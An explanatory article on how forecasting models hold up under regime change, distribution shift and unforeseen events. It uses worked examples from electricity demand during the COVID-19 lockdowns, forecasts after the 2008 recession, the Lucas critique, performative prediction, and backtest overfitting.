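# Robustness of forecasting models to regime change, distribution shift and unforeseen events

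## What does it mean for a forecasting model to be robust?

A forecasting model is a rule, fitted to past data, that uses present information to predict later values of something, such as electricity demand, inflation, traffic, share prices or the weather. It works as long as the future resembles the past in the respects that matter. That may not be the case when a government closes shops, a central bank changes its policy, or a summer is hotter than any on record. Robustness is roughly how little a model's forecasts worsen when something like this happens, and how quickly they improve again. Economists, statisticians and machine learning researchers have all studied robustness, but they mean somewhat different things by it.

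### A forecaster of electricity demand

Grid operators have to know roughly how much electricity people will use tomorrow, because they can store little of it and must schedule power stations in advance. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes a typical forecasting model. Its inputs are the temperature, the day of the week, the time of year, and demand one day and one week earlier. The model estimates a separate effect for each input and adds them up. For example, cold weather raises the forecast by a certain number of megawatts, and a Sunday lowers it. There are 48 versions of the model, one for each half hour of the day.

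Fitting means choosing the sizes of those effects so that the model would have done well on past data. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, set this out formally. If $X$ is the inputs, $Y$ is the outcome and $\theta$ is all the adjustable numbers in the model, then the forecast is $f_\theta(X)$. Fitting picks the $\theta$ with the smallest average error on past data, and $\theta$ then stays fixed while the model is in use. If the error is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, its average is the mean squared forecast error.

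A small error on the data used to fit a model is weak evidence that it will forecast well. A flexible enough model can overfit, which means it reproduces accidents of the sample that would not recur even if the system stayed the same. Modellers therefore hold some data back. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes the usual practice in machine learning, which is to split the data at random into a training set for fitting, a validation set for choosing between settings, and a test set for estimating the final model's error. For forecasting, a random split makes the test too easy because the training set would include the days on either side of each test day, so the test data should come later than the fitting data.

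Obst and colleagues fitted the French model to data from January 2012 to August 2019 and tested it from September 2019. Up to 15 March 2020, its forecasts missed by 1.39% on average, though a real operator would have done a little worse because the test used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts. In the following month, the first of the French lockdown, the average error was 4.83%.

Testing in the calm months could not have revealed this. Held-out data can expose overfitting, but only within the regime they come from, a regime being a stretch of time in which a system follows the same statistical pattern. The lockdown brought a regime change, a lasting change in that pattern, which economists also call a structural break. Chen and colleagues report a similar problem at California's grid operator, whose forecasts were 1.28% too high in April 2019 and 5.39% too high in April 2020,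 even after adjustments by hand. In Germany, however, forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, so the error changed direction and got slightly smaller. A change in the system can make a forecaster look more accurate if its forecasts were already off in the other direction.

### What can change

Electricity demand is a dynamic system because its next state depends partly on its present state and partly on outside influences and chance. A distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution of the data a model was fitted to and that of the data it is used on. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) includes differences between users or sensors as well as between dates, so there is a distribution shift when a model fitted to Paris is applied to Marseille, even if neither city's demand distribution changes over time.

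In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the distribution of outcomes for given inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. For example, a heat wave brings temperatures that were rare in the training data, while people respond to any given temperature as they always have. Covariate shift does harm mainly where the model had few training examples, and most of all when the model extrapolates, meaning it predicts for conditions outside the range of the training data.

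In other cases the relation between inputs and outcome changes, which researchers call concept shift or concept drift. Obst and colleagues found that during the lockdown the daily demand curve took on the shape of a Saturday's. The inputs for a mild Tuesday in March were the same as before, but they now went with a different outcome, and a model could not have learned this from any amount of data from before the lockdown.

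The distinction between the two is less clear in practice than in the notation. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists sensor replacement as a typical cause of covariate shift, because the underlying mechanism stays the same. But if the new thermometer reads two degrees high, the relation between the reading and demand changes even though people's response to the weather doesn't, and the model receives only the reading.

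A location shift is a regime change in which the long-run mean of a series moves to a new value. It can result from a change in the inputs or in their relation to the series. A model that keeps returning to the old mean will then repeatedly miss in the same direction. An outlier is a single discrepant value, such as demand on the day of a large power cut. *Seeing into the Future* (Castle and Hendry, 2019) treats an outlier as a temporary disturbance that should affect forecasts only temporarily, provided it is not too large.

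When an extreme value first appears, nobody can tell whether it is an outlier or the start of a location shift, but later observations distinguish the two. Hendry and Mizon (2014) explain why in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*. For any distribution with finite variance, a value ten or more standard deviations from the mean has a probability of at most 1 in 100, so two independent ones in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. After a shift in the mean, however, a cluster of values that far from the old mean is to be expected, because they are ordinary draws from the new distribution.

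Changes also differ in their timing. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual and incremental changes. An abrupt change happens in a single time step. During a gradual change, the old and new patterns alternate for a while, whereas an incremental change shifts the pattern a little at every step. A recurrent change brings back an old pattern.

*Drift Happens* (2026) notes that the kinds of shift rarely occur alone, and the pandemic combined several of them. In *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (2023), Prabowo, Chen and colleagues show that the demand of a building complex in central Melbourne shifted in the first lockdown and only partly shifted back once restrictions ended. A forecaster in mid-2020 had to guess which part of the change would last because, as *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*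 (2021) points out, it was not obvious which new habits, such as working from home or getting up later, would persist for months or years.

### Non-stationarity and distribution shift

A series is stationary if its mean, its variance and the correlation between values a given distance apart all stay the same over time. Non-stationarity and distribution shift can each occur without the other, but Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026) complain in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* that recent work often treats them as the same thing.

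Take a series that follows

$$x_t = \mu + \phi\,(x_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$ sets how strongly today's value carries over into tomorrow's. If $\phi$ lies between −1 and 1, the series keeps returning to its mean $\mu$ and is stationary. If $\phi = 1$, every shock stays in the series for good, and the spread of possible values grows without limit. That is a random walk, and it is non-stationary. But the rule behind it never changes. A forecaster that predicts the *change* from today to tomorrow meets the same distribution every day.

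The opposite case comes from Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*. Imagine a market that switches back and forth between calm and crisis with fixed probabilities. Over the long run the process is stationary. Any particular stretch of data may still hold more or fewer crises than the stretch in which the forecaster goes to work. If crises make up a share $\pi$ of the fitting data and a share $q$ of the period of use, the expected error changes by exactly

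$$(q - \pi)\,(R_{\text{crisis}} - R_{\text{calm}}),$$

where $R_{\text{crisis}}$ and $R_{\text{calm}}$ are the model's expected errors in the two states. Say a model gets 10% of its calls wrong in calm times and 50% in a crisis. If crises filled 10% of the fitting period and fill 40% of the period of use, its error rate rises by 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points. The model need not have overfitted at all.

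A longer record helps in Poudel's market because it will eventually contain crises in about their long-run proportion. After a lasting change, it doesn't help if the added data come from the old regime.

### How foreseeable was it?

Hendry and Mizon distinguish three kinds of unpredictability, which the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, explains with dice. Three sixes in a row should turn up about once in 216 tries, which is ordinary chance, or *intrinsic* unpredictability. Ten in a row should turn up about once in 60 million tries, and nobody can say when, so this is *instance* unpredictability. If a cheat has hidden a magnet that favours sixes, the odds that the other players worked out are wrong, and this is *extrinsic* unpredictability. Players can calculate the chance of even a very rare run if the dice are fair, but not if the dice have been rigged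 without their knowledge.

Someone who has only data, and no knowledge of the dice, must instead ask whether the event is in the record. Some events are rare but present in the data, like a severe cold spell. There are also plausible events that have not yet been observed, and events that nobody has thought of.

The lockdown fit each of these descriptions in turn. In August 2019, when the French fitting data end, demand modellers had little reason to consider a national stay-at-home order. Chen and colleagues note that nothing similar had happened since the modern grid was built. After Italy locked down on 9 March 2020, a French lockdown was plausible for about a week but still absent from French data. Obst and colleagues adjusted the French model using the changes already visible in Italian demand, and its typical error over the first two days was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for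 the unadjusted model. They did this in hindsight, so the result shows what a forecaster could have achieved rather than what anyone did at the time. By the summer, a lockdown was in the record as a rare event.

### Four senses of "robust"

Freiesleben and Grote argue that calling something robust is incomplete without saying what should stay stable, against changes in what, over which range of changes, and within what tolerance. For a forecasting model, the error is usually what should stay stable, and the distribution of the data is usually what changes. Even when both are specified, people use "robust" in at least four senses.

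Robustness most commonly means that a model's error rises only slightly when conditions change. This definition can mislead, because a model can look stable if it was inaccurate to begin with. Obst and colleagues also tested a model that used only past demand. Its error rose from 4.10% before the lockdown to 5.44% in the first month, while the main model's error rose from 1.39% to 4.83%. The demand-only model had the smaller rise but was less accurate in both periods.

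Robustness can also mean fast recovery. One version of the French model updated itself with each new observation, and its designers had set it to adapt sharply at the start of the lockdown. Its error from mid-April to early June was 1.62%, compared with 3.12% for the fixed model. A model whose error rises little at first doesn't always recover quickly. The model with the Italian adjustment did best in the first two days, but Italian demand picked up sooner than French demand, and without further updating the model's error was 6.09% from mid-April on.

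Robustness can also mean stating uncertainty accurately. Many forecasters give an interval along with their central forecast, and the share of outcomes that fall inside it is the interval's coverage. A 95% interval should have a coverage of about 95% both before and after a change. Castle and Hendry warn that most formulas for such intervals assume the model is true, and that the results can be "wildly wrong" when it isn't. A forecaster that makes a large error but gave a wide interval may serve its users better than one that makes a smaller error but gave a narrow interval.

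The remaining sense is a bounded worst case, and it has an exact definition. Choose a set $\mathcal{U}$ of probability distributions that the forecaster might meet. The worst-case risk of a forecaster $f$ is

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(f) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, such as the squared error, and $\mathbb{E}_Q$ is its average if the data follow distribution $Q$. The supremum ("sup") is the largest such average over the distributions in $\mathcal{U}$, or the limit the averages approach if none is largest. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey research on finding decisions with the smallest worst-case risk. They call $\mathcal{U}$ the ambiguity set.

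Which forecast is more robust depends on the situations in $\mathcal{U}$. Suppose a town's daily demand averages 100 megawatts with a standard deviation of 2, until a factory opens and the mean jumps to 110 with the same standard deviation. A constant forecast of 100 has a mean squared error of 2² = 4 before the jump and 2² + 10² = 104 after it. A constant forecast of 105 has a mean squared error of 2² + 5² = 29 in both cases. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains just these two situations, the worst-case risks are 104 and 29, so the forecast of 105 is more robust. If $\mathcal{U}$ also contains a situation in which a plant closes and the mean drops to 90, the worst-case risk is still 104 for the forecast of 100 but rises to 2² + 15² = 229 for the forecast of 105, so the forecast of 100 is more robust.

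Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs altered by an attacker, is a special case of the same criterion with a narrower set, as *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) explains. Classical robust statistics is less closely related. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that it deals with errors and outliers already in the fitting data, which the statistician tries to undo, whereas worst-case methods guard against changes after fitting.

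Researchers often build $\mathcal{U}$ by including every distribution within a certain distance of the observed data. Blanchet and colleagues describe one popular family of distances as giving an imagined opponent a limited budget to reweight the sample. The opponent can make cold spells ten times as common if the budget allows, but it cannot add a day that never occurred, because any distribution that includes one counts as infinitely far away. Such a set protects a forecaster against events that are rare but present in the data. However large the budget, a set built this way from French demand up to August 2019 would not have contained the lockdown.

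## Why does a model that fits the past fail when the system changes?

When a model's forecasts suddenly become much worse than its past record, the cause is mainly a shift in the long-run mean of the series rather than something important the model left out, according to Clements and Hendry (2010) in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*. Even a model that leaves out nothing can fail badly after such a shift. As long as the system stays the same, leaving out a great deal need not make a model forecast much worse than it fitted the past.

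### A wrong model in a stable system

Take a series that follows

$$y_t = m + 0.5\,(y_{t-1} - m) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where the long-run mean $m$ is 10 and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has mean 0 and variance 1. On average, the series closes half of its gap to $m$ in each period. After a value of 12, the best forecast is 11. A forecaster who knows the formula has a mean squared forecast error of 1, which is all noise, and nobody can do better.

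Suppose another forecaster doesn't realise that the last value matters and always forecasts 10. The mean squared forecast error is the variance of the series, which is 1/(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.33. These forecasts are less accurate than they could be, but they are just as accurate on new data as on past data, so they don't suddenly fail.

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show that this holds more generally. Let the outcome depend on $N$ variables $z_1, \dots, z_N$ with means $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_N$:

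$$y_t = \theta + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i\,(z_{i,t-1} - \kappa_i) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\theta$ is the long-run mean of $y$, and $\beta_i$ is the size of each variable's effect. A forecaster who doesn't know about half of these variables will leave out their terms. Each term is a deviation from a mean, so it averages zero, and leaving it out makes the errors more variable but doesn't make the forecasts too high or too low on average. The forecaster will already have seen that extra variability when fitting the model.

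A model can also fail, or seem to, when the system hasn't changed. If a modeller forces $\theta$ to be zero when it isn't, the forecasts will be biased. A forecaster can also underestimate the normal size of the errors, for example because successive errors are correlated, and then mistake ordinary errors for a breakdown. Overfitting can also make a model forecast less accurately than it fitted the past.

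### The right model after a jump in the mean

Now let $m$ jump from 10 to 14, and suppose the forecaster had exactly the right formula until then. Unaware of the jump, the forecaster goes on computing

$$\hat{y}_t = 10 + 0.5\,(y_{t-1} - 10) = 5 + 0.5\,y_{t-1},$$

while the outcomes now follow

$$y_t = 14 + 0.5\,(y_{t-1} - 14) + \varepsilon_t = 7 + 0.5\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Subtracting the forecast from the actual value gives an error of $2 + \varepsilon_t$. The last value cancels out, so the error has the same distribution in every period after the jump. The forecast is 2 too low on average, and the mean squared forecast error rises from 1 to 2² + 1 = 5.

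| Periods since the jump | Average outcome | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 13.75 | 11.75 |
| Many | 14 | 12 |

The forecasts rise because they depend partly on the last value, but they never catch up with the series, though they might appear to on a chart. Once the series has settled around 14, the formula still has a long-run mean of 10, so on average it forecasts a fall of 2 every period, and the fall doesn't happen. These errors continue until somebody changes the model or the old mean returns.

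With a general persistence $\phi$ in place of 0.5, the bias is $(1-\phi)$ times the jump. A model that relies heavily on the last value therefore has a small bias. A model that ignores it has a bias equal to the whole jump, so the forecaster who always forecasts 10 is eventually 4 too low. Ignoring the last value added little error before the jump, but it adds much more afterwards.

Economists' models usually cover several series at once and allow for growth. In the version that Castle and colleagues analyse, growth equals an average rate $\gamma$ plus a correction, which is $\alpha$ times the gap between the variables' present relation to one another and its long-run mean $\mu$. If $\gamma$ and $\mu$ move to $\gamma^*$ and $\mu^*$, the average error is

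$$(\gamma^* - \gamma) - \alpha\,(\mu^* - \mu).$$

The running example has no growth and $\alpha = -0.5$, which gives 0.5 × 4 = 2. According to Castle and Hendry, almost all regression models for time series belong to this class. So do dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive an economy's behaviour from assumptions about how households and firms decide.

Clements and Hendry point out that a structural break is as much a feature of the model as of the system, since a model with a term that switched from 10 to 14 at the right moment would not fail. But nobody could have estimated that term from data that ended before the jump.

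### Changes that leave the mean alone

Suppose instead that $m$ stays at 10 but the persistence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The old formula's error is now $0.3\,(y_{t-1} - 10) + \varepsilon_t$. This error averages zero because the series still averages 10. The mean squared forecast error rises only from 1 to 1.25.

For other purposes this is a big change, because 51% of a shock now remains after three periods, compared with 13% before. Forecasters might not notice for a long time, but a government that used the old model to judge how long the effects of a stimulus would last would be badly misled. Clements and Hendry warn more generally that such shifts are hard to detect and need not noticeably harm forecasts, but can seriously distort policy.

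The rule that other shifts mostly add variance holds only if those shifts leave the mean unchanged. We can also write the original formula as $y_t = 5 + 0.5\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. If the 0.5 becomes 0.8 while the 5 stays fixed, the long-run mean rises from 10 to 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25, so a change in persistence causes a large location shift. Castle and colleagues concede that in real economies the parameters are unlikely to change separately.

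Forecast errors can also fall mostly in one direction for reasons other than location shifts. Clements and Hendry examine seven possible sources of forecast error, without assuming a particular model, and ask whether each averages zero. An earlier shift that the modeller missed or a wrong figure for the present state of the system can cause bias. Wrong figures are a practical problem in economics because statistical agencies revise their first estimates. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports that inaccurate early data cause serious difficulties in forecasting GDP growth, but much less difficulty in forecasting inflation.

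### Output and unemployment after 2008

Castle and Hendry plot a long series of forecasts of US output, each covering the next eight quarters. From the start of the 2008 recession until output is close to its lowest point, forecast after forecast turns back up towards the old growth path while output keeps falling. The same thing happened in the running example, but in the opposite direction.

Castle and colleagues fitted several models to UK data from 1958 to 2007 and used them to forecast year-on-year output growth one quarter ahead, from early 2008 to mid-2011. One was a vector autoregression, which predicts growth from past values of growth, inflation and interest rates. Its forecasts were 1.2 percentage points too high on average, with a root mean squared error of 2.0 points. A random walk forecast, which repeats the latest growth rate, was only 0.1 points too high on average, with a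 root mean squared error of 1.6 points.

They also applied the coefficients of the failed vector autoregression to recent *changes* in the variables and added the result to the latest observed values. This forecast contains no fixed mean. The root mean squared error fell to 1.1 points, lower than that of the random walk. This would probably not have worked if the relations in the original model had been worthless, so the fixed mean seems to have caused most of the original error. However, the test used a single set of figures from July 2011, which is cleaner than the data forecasters had at the time.

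Professional forecasters did badly too. *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, by Potter of the New York Fed, examines why the bank's own economists, like most private forecasters, did not see the recession coming. The Federal Reserve's policy committee missed the start of the recession, underestimated its depth, and then repeatedly forecast too fast a recovery, according to an analysis by Lansing and Pyle summarised in the trade magazine Financial Advisor.

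The Bank of England's forecasts from staff judgement, a set of statistical models and its main DSGE model, COMPASS, all became less accurate after the financial crisis. Bank Underground's *How did the Bank’s forecasts perform before, during and after the crisis?* (2015) reports that the deterioration was especially marked for COMPASS's GDP growth forecasts. In a Bank working paper, Boneva suggests one reason may be that people making judgements implicitly draw on a broader range of information than the model does.

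A location shift may not be the whole explanation. In *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, Ng and Tambalotti (2012) try to measure how far the unusually calm decades before 2007 made a recession the size of the Great Recession appear nearly impossible. Underestimating the spread of outcomes in this way could have made forecasters overconfident even if their central forecasts had been reasonable.

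Some models of British unemployment, by contrast, forecast well through the 2008–09 recession and its aftermath. Output fell by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. In the early 1990s, unemployment had risen from 7% to 10% when output fell by just 2%. A model that forecast unemployment from output growth alone therefore predicted a large increase that never happened. Models that used the real interest rate minus the growth rate did well, and one had a root mean squared error of 0.8 percentage points over 2009–2014, compared with 1.0 for the random walk. Castle and colleagues suggest that growth and interest rates both shifted, but that their effects on unemployment roughly cancelled. This fits their theory that forecasts don't fail without a location shift, but there are only six annual forecasts, and the explanation was proposed after the results were known.

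### Why a crude rule can beat a correct model

A crude way to forecast the series whose mean jumped from 10 to 14 is to assume that the next value will equal the last one. Because this rule doesn't use the old mean, its errors average zero once the series has settled, and its mean squared forecast error is 1.33, compared with 5 for the old model.

Clements and Hendry give a more general reason. The latest observation comes from the system as it is now, so it already reflects every shift that has taken place, including shifts in variables that no economist has thought of. A rule based on that observation takes these shifts into account without anyone having to understand them. But it also carries the latest noise into the next forecast, and it doesn't predict the jump itself. In the first period its forecast is 2 too low on average, just like the old model's. Clements and Hendry admit that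 such a rule tracks events after they have happened more than it forecasts them.

Castle and Hendry therefore warn against judging how true a model is by how well it forecasts. In a stationary world, a model that includes the right causes will forecast better than one that omits them, but this is not necessarily so after location shifts. In the running example, the old model correctly implies that half of any gap closes each period. The crude rule falsely implies that shocks last forever, yet it forecasts better. Anyone who used that rule as a theory of how the series works would give bad policy advice.

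The defender of any theory could use this argument to excuse a failure by blaming an unforeseen shift, but that explanation can be checked. If only the mean has moved, the errors should be mostly in one direction from some date on, and correcting the mean should remove the bias. If it doesn't, something else is wrong. A failure means that at least one of the two, the theory or the assumption of a constant mean, was wrong. Finding out which requires going through the errors, as Ben Bernanke recommended in a review of the Bank of England's forecasting. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) responds to that recommendation.

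### When policy changes behaviour

Sometimes the policy that a model is supposed to assess causes the shift. The classic argument, now known as the Lucas critique, appears in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976). An economic model describes how people behave. Their behaviour depends on what they expect, and what they expect depends on how the government acts. So if the government changes its policy, the relations in the model will change too, and the old ones are a poor guide to the new policy's effects.

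One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates of its effect assumed that firms treat every tax change as permanent. A permanent credit makes machines cheaper this year and every year after, so there is no hurry. A temporary credit works more like a sale, and firms have a reason to buy before it ends. Let $q$ be the chance that a credit which is off this year will be on next year, and $p$ the chance that a credit which is on will stay on. In Lucas's model, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

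$$1 + r + (q - p)(1 - \delta),$$

where $r$ is the cost of capital and $\delta$ is the rate at which equipment wears out. Lucas sets these at 14% and 15% a year. For a permanent credit ($q = 0$, $p = 1$) the expression is 0.29. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one ($q = 0.2$, $p = 0$) it is 1.31, or about 4.5 times as much. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays.

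The critique's best-known target is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's account, sellers see the price of their own product rise before they can tell whether all prices are rising, so they produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. Suppose inflation has averaged 2%, and each point above that raises output by half a percent. In the data, output will then be 1% above normal whenever inflation is 4%. If the government now aims for 4% permanently, sellers will come to expect 4%, and output will return to normal. A model fitted to the old data will still forecast output 1% above normal. This is also a location shift, but one caused by the policy.

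The exact results assume that people make the best decisions they can given their expectations, and that they know the new policy rule. The second assumption is demanding, and Castle and Hendry note that after an unforeseen location shift, people's own expectations can be as wrong as the forecasters' models. Lucas accepts that people will learn only gradually when a government changes course without explanation, and concludes that their response is then unpredictable. He considers the critique fundamental for comparing policies but only occasionally important for short-term forecasting.

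The evidence suggests that how much a change in monetary policy alters an estimated relation depends on the relation. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, studied more than a century of British data and nearly a century of American data. They found sizeable shifts in wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed, mainly around the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the collapse of the Bretton Woods currency system in the late 1960s. The First World War also began in 1914, so the change in monetary regime may not be the only cause of the first shift. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found that the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates changed substantially after the Federal Reserve sharply changed its policy in October 1979. There was little sign of a direct effect on the Phillips curve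 until at least 1982, perhaps because people who set wages and prices revise their expectations more slowly than bond traders.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a navigation app forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers will switch to it and the traffic will get heavier. A bank's forecast can instead make the predicted outcome more likely. If the bank judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, the payments become harder to meet and default becomes more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative. A forecaster who ignores this influence will see its effects as a distribution shift.

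In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that publishing an economic forecast would necessarily invalidate it (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose that outcomes lie within fixed limits, and that publishing the forecast $\hat{y}$ leads to the outcome $R(\hat{y})$. If $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then at least one forecast will come true when published.

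For example, suppose the delay on a road is 30 minutes minus half the published forecast. A forecast of 30 minutes deters enough drivers that the delay is only 15 minutes, while a forecast of 20 minutes leads to a delay of exactly 20.

But the forecaster still has to find that forecast. The usual response to a distribution shift is to refit the model to new data. Suppose the app does this by publishing the last delay it observed. Starting from 30, its forecasts will be 15, 22.5, 18.75 and so on, getting closer to 20. Now suppose drivers react more strongly, and the delay is 50 minutes minus 1.5 times the forecast. A forecast of 20 would still come true. But if the app starts at 22, its next forecasts will be 17, 24.5 and 13.25, and the swings will keep growing.

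Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Refitting converges to a single stable model, meaning one that is the best fit to the data it gives rise to, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit, $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. With a squared error and a single published number, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so an extra minute in the forecast must change the delay by less than a minute. The loss must also be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with no flat stretches. If any of these conditions fails, refitting may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so with each refit the forecast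 alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Outside these conditions, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). The paper proves that methods which keep updating the model can still reach a form of stability, whatever the response to the forecasts, if their accumulated loss stays close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related results for language models.

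A stable model can still be a poor one. The bank's forecasts may look accurate because its high interest rates cause the defaults it predicted, and the bank cannot tell from its data that a different model would have led to fewer defaults and smaller errors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

The basic theory also assumes that publishing the same model always produces the same distribution of data. This excludes drivers learning to distrust the app, as well as changes from outside. If roadworks raise the 30 in the first traffic example to 45, the delay will be 35 minutes when the app forecasts 20. Refitting will then move the forecasts towards 30 minutes, the new value that comes true when published, but only after the app has been wrong.

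## How does overfitting to the past differ from a change in the system?

An overfitted model is wrong from its first day in use, because it learned some of the noise in the past data along with the real patterns. When a regime change causes the errors, the model may have been accurate until then. In both cases the forecasts are worse than the model's performance on past data suggested, so people easily mistake one problem for the other and choose the wrong remedy. A simpler model or a longer data record helps against overfitting. After a regime change, the forecaster needs data from the new regime or a model that relies less on the old one.

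### Telling them apart

Suppose a forecaster has 100 observations of the series from the previous section, which closes half of its gap to a mean of 10 in each period and has noise with variance 1. The forecaster doesn't know which variables matter, so the model has 20 adjustable numbers: a constant, the effect of the last value, and the effects of 18 variables unrelated to the series. Each number absorbs about a hundredth of the noise during fitting, so the mean squared error on the fitting data is about 0.8, lower than the true formula's error of about 1. The mean of the series later jumps to 14. On new data from before the jump, the 18 irrelevant effects make the forecasts noisier, and the error is about 1.25.

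| Model | Fitting data | Unseen data, same regime | After the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 numbers, 100 observations | 0.8 | about 1.25 | between 5 and 6 |
| 20 numbers, 10,000 observations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| True formula for the old regime | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

If a model is less accurate on unseen data from the same period than on the data used to fit it, that suggests overfitting. A further drop in accuracy on later data suggests that the system has changed. The French electricity model had forecast well on unseen data until the lockdown, so overfitting is a poor explanation for its later errors.

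With 10,000 observations (second row of the table), the accidents average out, the useless effects shrink to almost nothing, and the model forecasts about as well as the true formula. But after the jump it fails as badly as the true formula does, because the extra data only made its estimate of the old mean more precise.

Data from several regimes are more useful than data from one. In *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading*, Le Grice (2026) chose the settings of stock-picking models by how well the models performed across three kinds of market, since settings tuned on one period may suit only that period. The best combination of models earned 51% in a simulation of 2025. However, a single test year is weak evidence, and the next market may resemble none of the three.

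### When the diagnostic misleads

The diagnostic works only if the unseen data are really unseen. If days are split at random between training and test sets, a flexible model that takes the date as an input can estimate each test day's value from the days around it. In the running example, a missing value can be estimated from the values on both sides with a mean squared error of 0.8, while no forecast from past values alone can do better than 1. The model will do well on the test and lose accuracy only on later data, where the next day's value is not available, and its users may mistake this for a change in the system. Holding out whole blocks of time, with a gap on either side, mostly prevents this. Pretrained forecasting models can have a similar problem if their training data included the test series.

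Using one test set many times has the same effect. If a modeller tries fifty models and keeps the one with the best test score, some of that score is luck. The model then performs worse in use than it did on the test set, and again it looks as if the world has changed.

The two losses can also interact, because a change in the system can increase the harm from estimation errors that mattered little before. In the first row of the table, the model might put the effect of the last value at 0.6 instead of 0.5. This error hardly affects the forecast while the series stays near 10, but it moves the forecast by 0.4 when the series is at 14.

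### The best of a thousand worthless rules

Repeated testing is a particular problem in finance, where a computer can try thousands of trading rules on the same price history. Such a simulation is called a backtest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, work out how good the best rule will look if none of them has any value. They measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is a rule's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns, and expressed per year. Over one year, the estimated Sharpe ratio of a worthless rule is roughly a standard normal variable, so a ratio of 2 means two standard errors above zero. The expected best of $N$ independent worthless rules is approximately

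$$E[\max\nolimits_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N}\right] + \gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right].$$

Here $Z^{-1}[p]$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$, $\gamma$ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant) and $e$ is about 2.718. The formula gives 1.57 for 10 rules and about 3.25 for 1,000. A single worthless rule, chosen in advance, would reach 3.25 less than once in 1,500 tries.

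A longer history helps, because luck averages out over time. With $y$ years of data the expected best falls by a factor of $\sqrt{y}$. So if an investor wants to see a Sharpe ratio of $S$, the backtest should cover at least

$$\left(\frac{E[\max_N]}{S}\right)^2 \text{ years.}$$

If 45 independent trading rules are tested on five years of data, the best one is expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if all of them are worthless. With a thousand rules, it would take more than ten years of data to keep that expected ratio from rising above 1.

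The correction is therefore simple if the number of trials is known, but Bailey and colleagues complain that researchers almost never report it. Trials are also hard to count, because many rules are near copies of one another. In one demonstration, they generated about four years of daily prices by a random walk and searched 8,800 rules of the form "buy on this day of the month and hold for so many days". The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. The formula would give about 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules, so the search was probably equivalent to testing far fewer independent rules. They suggest estimating that number with principal component analysis, which measures how many separate patterns a set of series contains. Even then, they regard the minimum length as necessary but not sufficient.

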